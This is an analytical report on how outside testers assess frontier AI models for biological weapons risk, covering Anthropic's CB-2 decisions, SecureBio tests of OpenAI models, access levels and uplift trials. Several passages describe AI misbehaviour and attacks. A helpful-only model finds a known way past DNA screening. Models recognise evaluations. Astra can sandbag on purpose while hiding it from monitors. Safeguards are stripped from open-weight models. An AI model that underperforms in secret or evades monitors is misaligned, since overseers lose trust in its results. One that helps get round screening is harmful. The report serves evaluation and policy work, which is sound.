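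Even so, this exercise comes closer than any question set to testing whether a model can replace a rare specialist, which is the concern behind CB-2. Anthropic was right to take it seriously, and it would be worth repeating with more teams, including some that work without the model.

### Plans that did not survive grading

Results were less alarming in tests where outsiders graded other people's work. In April, ten biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons or biodefence had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. External experts judged no plan to be both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed, and considered the results similar to those for earlier models.

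In another trial of Mythos Preview, 12 biologists used it to write a laboratory procedure for a difficult but already published virus. They made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. People who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

For Mythos 5, each of five teams had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap.

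The red-teamers had judged their own scenarios largely feasible. Some of this difference must come from skill, because the red-teamers were weapons or biodefence specialists and the trial participants were not. But the red-teamers also graded their own work, while other experts graded the participants' plans. A fairer comparison would send both sets of plans to the same graders without saying who wrote them.

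### "Significantly uplift", but below the threshold

Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

Both statements can be true because Anthropic reworded the threshold in May. The old threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" threat actors, which, taken literally, is very close to what Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5. The new one requires that a model be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, which is more than making an expert team faster.

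Anthropic was already using the stricter test in April, before Mythos 5, when it compared Mythos Preview with continuous access to a world-leading expert. It also acknowledged then that Mythos Preview and many other models would meet a very literal reading of the old wording, and said it would probably revise the policy. This supports Anthropic's description of the change as a clarification. But Anthropic made the change two weeks before it published its first close decision on CB-2, and outsiders who prefer the old wording could accept all of its evidence and reach the opposite verdict.

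Three pieces of evidence favoured a CB-2 finding: the crop exercise, the model's good judgment in Dyno's virus-shell test when given potentially misleading data, and the red-teamers' reports. Experts called the model the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

Against this, Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered truly new. It also had poor strategic judgment, making overoptimistic plans and carrying out requests it recognized as flawed. Anthropic added that AI models usually do worse in real work than on tests, and that getting the best from this one required expertise in both science and language models.

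Under the current definition, Anthropic's argument that these weaknesses are reassuring is reasonable. A well-resourced team has experts who could correct many of the model's mistakes, as the red-teamers did, but it would be using the model to replace a specialist it lacks, and that specialist is the person most likely to notice errors in that field. The argument is weaker as a case that the model is safe, because speeding up a team that already has its specialists could also be dangerous. Anthropic also could not test whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

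Anthropic strengthened its protections anyway. Fable 5 has new classifiers for frontier biology, and Anthropic's own apps send blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted users can apply for the full capabilities. But Anthropic thinks a skilled state attacker could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it. It considers the overall risk low partly because it does not believe such states are prioritising this. An outside biologist cannot check that belief, though a government might be able to.

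The June judgment has also influenced later ones. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and therefore gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. If the experts' evidence about Mythos 5 was misleading, the decision about Opus 5 may be wrong too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest model in the Mythos line is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

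### Did anyone outside confirm the verdict?

Anthropic's June system card cites no outside body that agreed with its CB-2 decision. But it does cite one on the risk of automated AI research, saying that tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

The US government's part in the biological tests has become less visible. Two of Anthropic's earlier system cards, including one published in early 2026, included a section on red-teaming with CAISI in their biological results. The cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 have no such section. Anthropic says that government organisations were among the outsiders who received Mythos Preview, and that outside testing covered biology and informed its assessment, but it doesn't report what those organisations found.

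The closest thing to outside confirmation is *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about a later model. It agrees that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. Because the review relies on evidence that Anthropic chose to publish, it can confirm that the conclusion follows from that evidence, but not that Anthropic left nothing out.

The review is more valuable for its criticisms. It calculates that Anthropic's decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also estimates that people doing Dyno's RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the score may understate what the model can do. Its main criticism is that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it gave outsiders a near-final version to examine for other dangers.

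### Do contractors count as independent?

Contractors get access that a fully independent critic would struggle to obtain, such as use of a helpful-only model before release. Some test several models in succession and can compare them. Two experts who had tested Opus 4.6, for example, gave Mythos Preview higher feasibility scores on the same scenarios. Contractors can also change what Anthropic measures. Without SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and Dyno, Anthropic would have had almost none of its automated biological tests.

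But Anthropic chooses what to ask the experts. It asked them how much the model helps and whether a plan would work, and it does not report asking any of them whether Mythos 5 crosses CB-2. This is also why no expert is on record disagreeing with the verdict. An expert who thought the model had crossed the threshold could have given it a high rating, but would have had no further say.

METR (2026) did the kind of review that is missing here, but on another part of Anthropic's work. With access to some non-public material, it examined the company's argument, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In its original review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim could still be correct, but someone hired to rate a model's answers would have no occasion to raise this objection.

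Anthropic has since found a serious biology-related gap in that same February report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological classifiers had not been running on its platforms for collecting human feedback. This lasted eleven months and affected about 50,000 people, many of whom had not been adequately screened. Anthropic checked the conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse, and corrected its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

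The experts' work, as Anthropic describes it, would not have exposed this problem, because they were studying what the model could do. An independent reviewer might have missed it too, but could at least have asked where the classifiers were switched off. The case also shows a risk of giving many outsiders access. Anthropic admits that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have gained access by taking a red-teaming job with one of its vendors.

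Contractors can therefore give good, independent evidence about a model's abilities if Anthropic publishes their ratings in full. But they can't independently check the CB-2 verdict unless Anthropic lets them judge the threshold and publish their answer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out a similar problem across the industry: nothing requires developers to act on what outside testers find.

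An outside assessor could check the decision properly without new experiments. The Mythos 5.1 review suggests giving the assessor all the non-public evidence behind the decision, answering follow-up questions, and letting the assessor publish a conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, can already order an external review of the company's Risk Reports. It did not order one for the August 2026 report, which again concluded that Anthropic's models fall short of CB-2. thezvi (2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) thinks the Trust should do so for the next report at the latest.

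## GPT-5.6 Sol and open-weight models: what each level of access lets a tester learn

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model that followed GPT-5.5, to a limited set of organisations on June 26, 2026. SecureBio had already tested two versions with OpenAI's content filters off: the launch candidate, which still had its trained refusals, and a helpful-only version of the same checkpoint.

In one of SecureBio's tasks, the model has to design DNA sequences that get past the screening suppliers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The launch candidate refused outright, as other leading models with safeguards had. The helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task. On most attempts it identified a known way to evade one commercial screening program, though SecureBio thought a malicious person would find the method inconvenient.

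The model was capable of the task, and anyone who could get past its refusals or steal an unprotected copy could use that ability. If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it could have reported only a refusal, and readers might have assumed that the model was incapable of the task.

Refusals had much less effect on other tests. The launch candidate set records on three of SecureBio's four question sets. On ABLE, the protein-design exercise, it matched or beat every earlier model on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. So refusals hide the most on tasks that are openly about misuse, where testers most want to know what the model can do.

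OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the screening record, and none of OpenAI's own seven biology tests covers screening. SecureBio's result is therefore plausibly a new finding, although OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff already knew. Its practical importance seems modest because the method was already known. OpenAI also reports SecureBio's conclusion that the model could give substantial uplift to some people, such as laboratory experts with little computing experience, but had important limitations in judgment.

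### How often the product refused

After the limited release, SecureBio ran BioTIER, its test of refusals, on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones. It answered the other high-risk prompts without any jailbreak, although SecureBio thought it should refuse them. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining trained refusals with filters.

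OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the next flagship, reports that Sol, tested without the monitor that checks its answers, responded safely to 94.3% of OpenAI's severe prompts and 91.1% of its dual-use ones.

Both sets of figures can be correct, because the prompts are different and each organisation decides for itself what a model should refuse. OpenAI may consider some of the answers acceptable, as it did with most of the submissions that biologists thought unsafe in the ChatGPT agent tests. SecureBio has also noted that the answers Sol gave vary considerably in risk, so one can't assume that a third of them were dangerous. But OpenAI's test can only measure how well the model follows OpenAI's policy, and an outside test is needed to compare that policy with what independent biologists would want.

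GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, refused 82.9% of the prompts that SecureBio thought it should refuse. It also answered fewer of the harmless ones (95.3%). OpenAI's tests show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests, but unnecessary refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI says it improved Astra's training where earlier models' refusals had been weak, but doesn't say whether SecureBio's result prompted this.

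### Six levels of access

SecureBio could learn about both the hidden capability and the weak refusals because it had different versions of the model. The table lists the main levels of access, from least to most. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new material. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

| Access | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
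|---|---|---|
| Public product | What a user gets by asking, and whether a particular attack works | What the model could do without its protections |
| Content filters off | How well the trained refusals hold up alone | What the model can do on tasks it refuses, or how safe the finished product is |
| Helpful-only model | What the model can do for someone who has got past all the refusals | How difficult it is to get past them |
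| The model's reasoning and the safeguard design | Why a test or an attack succeeded or failed | How soon an attacker without this information would succeed |
| Fine-tuning | What someone could get from the model by training it further | That better training would not get more |
| Full weights | What the model's internal layers contain, and whether its safeguards survive tampering | What a person could achieve in a laboratory |

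A tester with more access can't always answer the questions that a tester with less access can. For example, someone who has only the weights of a commercial model can't test the company's filters, because these run separately. An outside group that wants to assess both capability and safeguards needs at least two versions of the model.

### Scores that depend on refusals

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with only the content filters off, and the model's refusals interfered with the testing. Refusals also interfere with OpenAI's own tests, and for GPT-6 Astra it reports two scores on each test.

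| OpenAI's test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

On the tacit knowledge test, whether Astra is above or below the threshold depends on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores of 63% and 90% correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or partial answers. The score is 63% if those 16 count as wrong, 90% if they count as correct, and 86% if they are left out, as SecureBio does. Astra's real ability could be anywhere between 63% and 90%. OpenAI uses the 90% figure as a cautious upper bound, which is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but it also warns that some large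 jumps in these scores come mostly from Astra's safety training.

Testing a helpful-only model would narrow the range. OpenAI used one in its new tests of whether Astra had reached Critical, but it reports no helpful-only scores for the four tests above.

Even a helpful-only model only approximates the ordinary version, since it was trained differently. OpenAI's helpful-only Astra did slightly better than the ordinary version at predicting how well certain viruses enter cells (0.45 compared with 0.42), but worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein (0.35 compared with 0.40). The differences are small and may be noise, but they suggest that a careful tester should run both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

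### Reading the reasoning and the safeguard design

Current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but developers usually show users a summary at most. Testers who can read the raw reasoning can sometimes see why a model failed. METR (2026) could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning for its tests of software tasks. OpenAI also gave METR the final checkpoint, a helpful-only version, a setup guide and written answers about the company's main safety claims. SecureBio doesn't mention access to the raw reasoning in its summary of the biological tests.

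OpenAI's test on picking out the protein that binds a target shows why such records matter. GPT-5.5 did far worse than random guessing on this test, Astra scored 0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. When OpenAI examined transcripts, it found that some interim versions of the model had worked out from a label left in the test environment by OpenAI staff how many correct answers to expect, a number that was supposed to be secret. Nobody could have discovered this flaw from the final scores, and OpenAI has now retired the test.

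Access to the safeguard design helps attackers in a similar way. UK AISI had read the monitor's reasoning and policy text when it found its seven universal attacks in 2025. For Astra, four private red-teaming organisations could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which OpenAI calls "grey-box" access. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI's internal red-teamers had more resources. Much of their work used the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which OpenAI says made jailbreaks easier to find. One part of their automated testing used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking, and OpenAI added protections against them.

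The internal team seems to have found something here that the outsiders missed, but the comparison is unfair because the two groups had different access and OpenAI may have judged their findings by different standards. The result is also hard to apply to biology, because OpenAI explains how it rated the severity of hacking jailbreaks but not biological ones, and doesn't say how many hours the four organisations spent on biology. The four organisations' result is therefore closer to no finding about biological safeguards than to confirmation that the safeguards work.

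### Why a failed test is weak evidence

If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it. A failure doesn't prove that the model is incapable, because the model may have refused, the tester may have used poor prompts or too little computing power, or the software may have broken, as it did during SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent.

How much a failure proves depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has some ability. If a model with that ability would still fail half the time, one failure lowers the chance only to 33%. If it would fail only one time in twenty, the chance falls to about 5%. More access is valuable largely because it removes causes of failure other than a lack of ability, so a capable model would fail less often.

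OpenAI accepts that its tests, and those of its outside partners, give a lower bound on what a model can do. Different prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. Yet it decided that Astra falls short of Critical in biology because the model scored below the threshold on all four tests it now uses for that level. Three of the four are new, and OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It consulted 14 outside experts on where to set the thresholds for those three.

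The failures are still useful evidence. OpenAI used unpublished laboratory data, so the model couldn't look up the answers, and it ran a helpful-only version on the three new tests. These choices rule out refusals and memorised answers as explanations for the results. The tests don't show what the model could do if someone trained it specifically for the task.

### Is black-box access enough?

Testers have "black-box" access if they can only send requests and read the answers. Critics often say this isn't enough for a proper audit. Testers see only how the model responds to the requests they thought of, which may be a tiny and unrepresentative sample. They often can't tell whether a model can't do a task or won't. They also can't check the developer's explanation of a surprising result, or examine the worst case, in which someone has the weights and can change the model.

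A lack of access can also prevent simple comparisons between models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. It wanted to compare how often successive models noticed they were being tested, but it had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as its baseline.

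The criticism of black-box access is right about capabilities, especially when a developer wants to rule one out. It is weaker for safeguards, because most attackers also have only black-box access. SecureBio needed only the released model to show that GPT-5.6 Sol answered a third of the high-risk prompts. Extra access also helps little if a group lacks the staff or computers to use it. A small team of biologists might learn more from another week with a helpful-only model than from the weights.

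Developers restrict access partly for security, since every additional copy or user creates another opportunity for theft. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and limits who can use them. Anthropic has admitted that a malicious person could probably have got in through a red-teaming job, so the concern is realistic. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as raw reasoning that could help a competitor train its own model. METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

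Some results are also dangerous in themselves. OpenAI keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks out of its public documents, but it has shown them to selected outsiders for criticism. That seems a reasonable compromise, and it suggests that hazardous information is more a reason to limit publication than to limit testing. Security is a better argument against handing over weights, but a developer could keep the weights on its own computers and fine-tune the model there to an outsider's specification.

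### What open weights add

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone, including people with bad intentions, can then study these "open-weight" models, fine-tune them and examine their internal layers without permission.

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left out data on viruses that infect humans, hoping the model would know little about them. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes how Wei, Siegel, Henderson and their colleagues, including some from SecureBio, tested this with a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval.

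They found that less than an hour of further training on a single high-end chip restored much of the missing knowledge. Even without that training, information in the model's internal layers predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as a different model trained on unfiltered data. A tester who saw only the model's ordinary output could have concluded that the filtering had worked.

The recovered ability was modest. The model's predictions of mutation effects had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real results, on a scale from 0 to 1, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable malicious use. They could test predictions of the severity of viral disease only for influenza A. Full access therefore showed that the safeguard was weak, but also that the model did not yet have much dangerous ability to block.

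Language models raise a more immediate concern because they can give practical advice. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says her team tested several open-weight models and found them quite comparable in capability to frontier models. She says removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". An outside tester can therefore make a helpful-only version without asking the developer, and a good refusal score for an open-weight model is weak evidence of what a capable attacker could get from it.

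Guerra also stresses that information is one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, and release it. Measuring how much a model helps with the whole process is very hard, so researchers test parts of it separately. Access to the full weights doesn't solve this problem, because the remaining uncertainty is about people and laboratories.

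OpenAI faced these issues when it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. It could not recall the model or add filters later, so it first tried to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Its researchers gave the model access to web browsing and trained it to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating a biological threat. The trained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

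Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the method but did not repeat the experiment. OpenAI said this was because few outside organisations have the equipment to train models on that scale. The reviewers' recommendations led to some changes. The review was useful because a flaw in the training could have made the worst case look too mild, and the reviewers could look for one without running anything.

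The study is stronger evidence than an ordinary failed test, because OpenAI was trying to make the model dangerous and had more expertise than most attackers. But the finding that the model did worse than o3 is only limited reassurance, because o3 had done so well against expert virologists. Attackers may also develop better training methods later and apply them to the weights, which will still be available.

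### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which is getting harder to defend. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 checks both the task and the test environment before proceeding or refusing. It often detects a mismatch between the stated purpose and the files it has been given, and then refuses. This is useful when a malicious user disguises a request, but it also means that a tester's unconvincing scenario could produce a refusal that a more convincing one would have avoided.

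In Apollo Research's tests, which weren't about biology, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model's real tendencies. The rate of evaluation awareness depends on the test, and was only 9.6% when OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work by its own staff.

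A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, states that the model can sandbag undetected in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities. When it told Astra to do badly, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the instruction had the same effect on Sol. A monitor read each model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed on purpose and tried to hide it.

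A 16-point drop is large for these tests. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, Astra scores only about six points higher than GPT-5.5. A new model that deliberately underperformed by 16 points could look weaker than one released months earlier.

OpenAI's results show that Astra can sandbag when told to, but they give no evidence that it has ever sandbagged a biology test on its own initiative. When OpenAI asked it to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but did not tell it to evade detection, it did not try to hide the underperformance. The results do show that reasoning with no sign of sandbagging is no longer good evidence that a model performed as well as it could. Testing a helpful-only model doesn't solve this problem, because a model that doesn't refuse may still underperform. Fine-tuning on correct answers may help by training the model to use knowledge it already has, but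 it may also add new knowledge.

### SecureBio's test of Astra

SecureBio tested Astra before release with better access than it had for GPT-5.5: a launch-type checkpoint, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. According to OpenAI, Astra set a record of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It was roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol on human pathogens but worse on World-Class Biology, scoring 61.6% compared with Sol's 67.6%.

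There are simpler explanations than sandbagging for a more capable model scoring lower, though in principle it could be sandbagging. The six-point gap is about six questions out of 96. SecureBio also leaves out refused questions, so if the two models refused different ones, their scores cover different sets. A World-Class Biology score for the helpful-only version would have ruled out differing refusals as an explanation, but OpenAI doesn't give one.

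Astra did better on longer tasks. On six tasks that required rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers, its helpful-only version reached 83% of the original tools' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that produced usable protein designs within the time and computing limits.

On the DNA-screening task, the two helpful-only models scored almost the same, 0.728 for Astra and 0.726 for Sol. But Astra produced the first response to receive full credit for both the quality of its strategy and getting past the screening. SecureBio's experts reviewed that response and identified possible problems with its efficiency and reliability, so it is uncertain whether the method would work in practice.

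## Controlled trials of uplift: checking the experts' impressions

Red-teamers often can't tell whether a model's advice would work in practice, as SecureBio's experts couldn't with Astra's DNA-screening answer. They read a model's answers and predict how much those answers would help someone else, usually someone with much less training. A controlled trial measures this directly by giving a model to some people but not others and comparing what the two groups achieve.

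### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers randomly assign people to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the graders don't know who had a model. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be about equally able and motivated, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

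The researchers also choose a primary endpoint in advance, which is the one outcome that will decide whether the trial found an effect. A large trial produces dozens of comparisons, and a few will favour the model by chance, so researchers who picked their main result afterwards could almost always report some uplift.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement. This is sensible because a model that gives confident wrong answers could leave a novice worse off than a search engine would.

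### Two early studies

In a RAND exercise published in 2024, small teams planned a biological attack. RAND randomly gave some teams a language model as well as the internet and found no statistically significant difference in viability between their plans and the other teams' (p = 0.64), according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The exercise had only 15 teams, of several types, so it could have detected only a very large effect. The models dated from summer 2023.

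OpenAI published a larger study with Gryphon Scientific in the same year. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Some of each group, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4. Average accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The participants wrote answers and did no laboratory work.

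### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2026, the few public trials that included hands-on laboratory work were short or had at most about ten participants. The trial of large language model (LLM) assistance in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had 153 participants. Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

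Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and left them to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The 77 people in the model group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked.

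The primary endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Some of the secondary results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 63%, with a p-value of 0.025. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, and a common adjustment would have required a p-value below 0.0125 for significance.

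People with models also got further through the work. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with models. This pattern fits a modest benefit, but the 21 steps aren't separate pieces of evidence, because the same people were moving through them.

### What so few successes can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so we can learn much more from the trial about how hard the work is than about how much the models helped. Four of the 77 people who had the models succeeded, so the true success rate for novices with these models is unlikely to be above about 13%. That is good evidence that few novices could have done this work in eight weeks with the models of mid-2025.

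The relative effect is far less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the primary result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a sample of 150 would have been large enough to detect that difference. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

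An effect of that size could matter, because doubling a 6.6% success rate would mean about seven more successes if 100 determined novices attempted the work. The trial could easily have missed such an increase.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a 2.5-fold increase. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%.

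The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint. It also covers only one task. The estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.3, with a similarly wide interval. The best guess is that the models helped a little. The trial doesn't show that they gave no help, but it makes a fivefold effect on an ordinary laboratory task look unlikely.

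### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, most of them SecureBio's, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. People without a scientific background answered the written questions, and people with a technical background and some programming experience did the longer tasks.

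Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and more than 17% with models, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Multiplying the odds for a 5% chance (1 to 19) by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts using the internet. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. They scored lower than the experts on the molecular biology test, 25.3% to 32.5%.

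The main weakness is the sample. Only ten people answered the written questions, which make up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in ability but isn't random assignment. The other 47 typically did one task each. Most of the ten were paid staff, and some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, so they may have used the models better than an ordinary novice would. Still, an increase from 5% to 17% is too large for these flaws to explain easily.

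The study also found that about 90% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations. This conclusion is too strong because the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a well-designed safeguard should let many of its questions through.

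### Why the two results differ

The choice of models doesn't explain most of the difference. Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, although few of Zhang's participants used Opus 4.

A more likely explanation is that a model can answer a written question by itself, and the novice only has to copy the answer. The models usually scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. Many participants would have done better if they had trusted the model more.

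Growing a cell culture takes hands-on work that a chatbot can't do for the user. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show what a technique looks like. The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch, and often gave incorrect sequences and supplies to people who asked for help assembling DNA. People with models placed their first order sooner, but were no more likely to order the right materials.

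The endpoints differ too. Zhang's novices got credit for each correct answer, while Hong's had to complete all three core tasks to count as successful. Someone with a 50% chance at each of three independent tasks would complete all three only one time in eight.

In the computer study, much of the models' help may have come from finding information. The advantage of having a model disappeared on a long virology task for which both groups received the key scientific paper (53% with models and 58% without). This evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. But it fits SecureBio's finding that ChatGPT agent improved on o3 mainly where a task required a literature search.

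The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring separately how much AI helps people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. Current evidence suggests that models help a great deal with finding information and much less with the physical work.

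### Trials since February 2026

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested whether an unnamed pre-release model helped people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The biological part involved 139 people with a little biology training. One group planned with the internet alone, another with the model from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been made with the model.

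For biology, they found no "material" uplift, and the effect was the smallest of the four areas. To count as material, a gain had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, for both new and revised plans, so a smaller but real benefit would not have qualified. However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any gain in revised plans could have come from the extra day, which favoured the model in that comparison. The same design did detect material uplift for radiological weapons, so it was capable of finding an effect.

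The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a much smaller trial. Reflection AI gave ten people Beam, the model it developed, and ten others Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. The average was higher for Kimi (6.6 compared with 0.4) almost entirely because one person in that group scored 56.

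Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't show that because it had no internet-only group. It does show that a typical novice made little progress in five hours with either model. The person who scored 56 may also matter more than the average, because one successful attacker would be enough to cause a disaster. Anthropic's recent trials, in which biologists used its models to write plans and procedures, have the same gap, since the published comparisons are mostly with earlier models.

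### Did the experts overstate the risk?

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the most direct comparison of expert judgment with measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. The forecasters included 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts.

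| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Their main mistake was to overestimate how many novices would succeed with only the internet, which they put at 30%. This suggests that they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. They predicted that the models would raise the success rate to 40%, an increase by a factor of about 1.3, which is close to what Hong's combined analysis later estimated.

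If red-teamers make the same mistake, they will be better at judging whether a model's answer is useful than whether a novice could act on it. These forecasters weren't red-teaming a model, but many red-teamers have a similar background. Red-teamers' sessions are also short. SecureBio's two virologists spent about ten hours with ChatGPT agent, whereas the laboratory participants could have spent about 40 hours on the work by week eight. Participants with models rated them as less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

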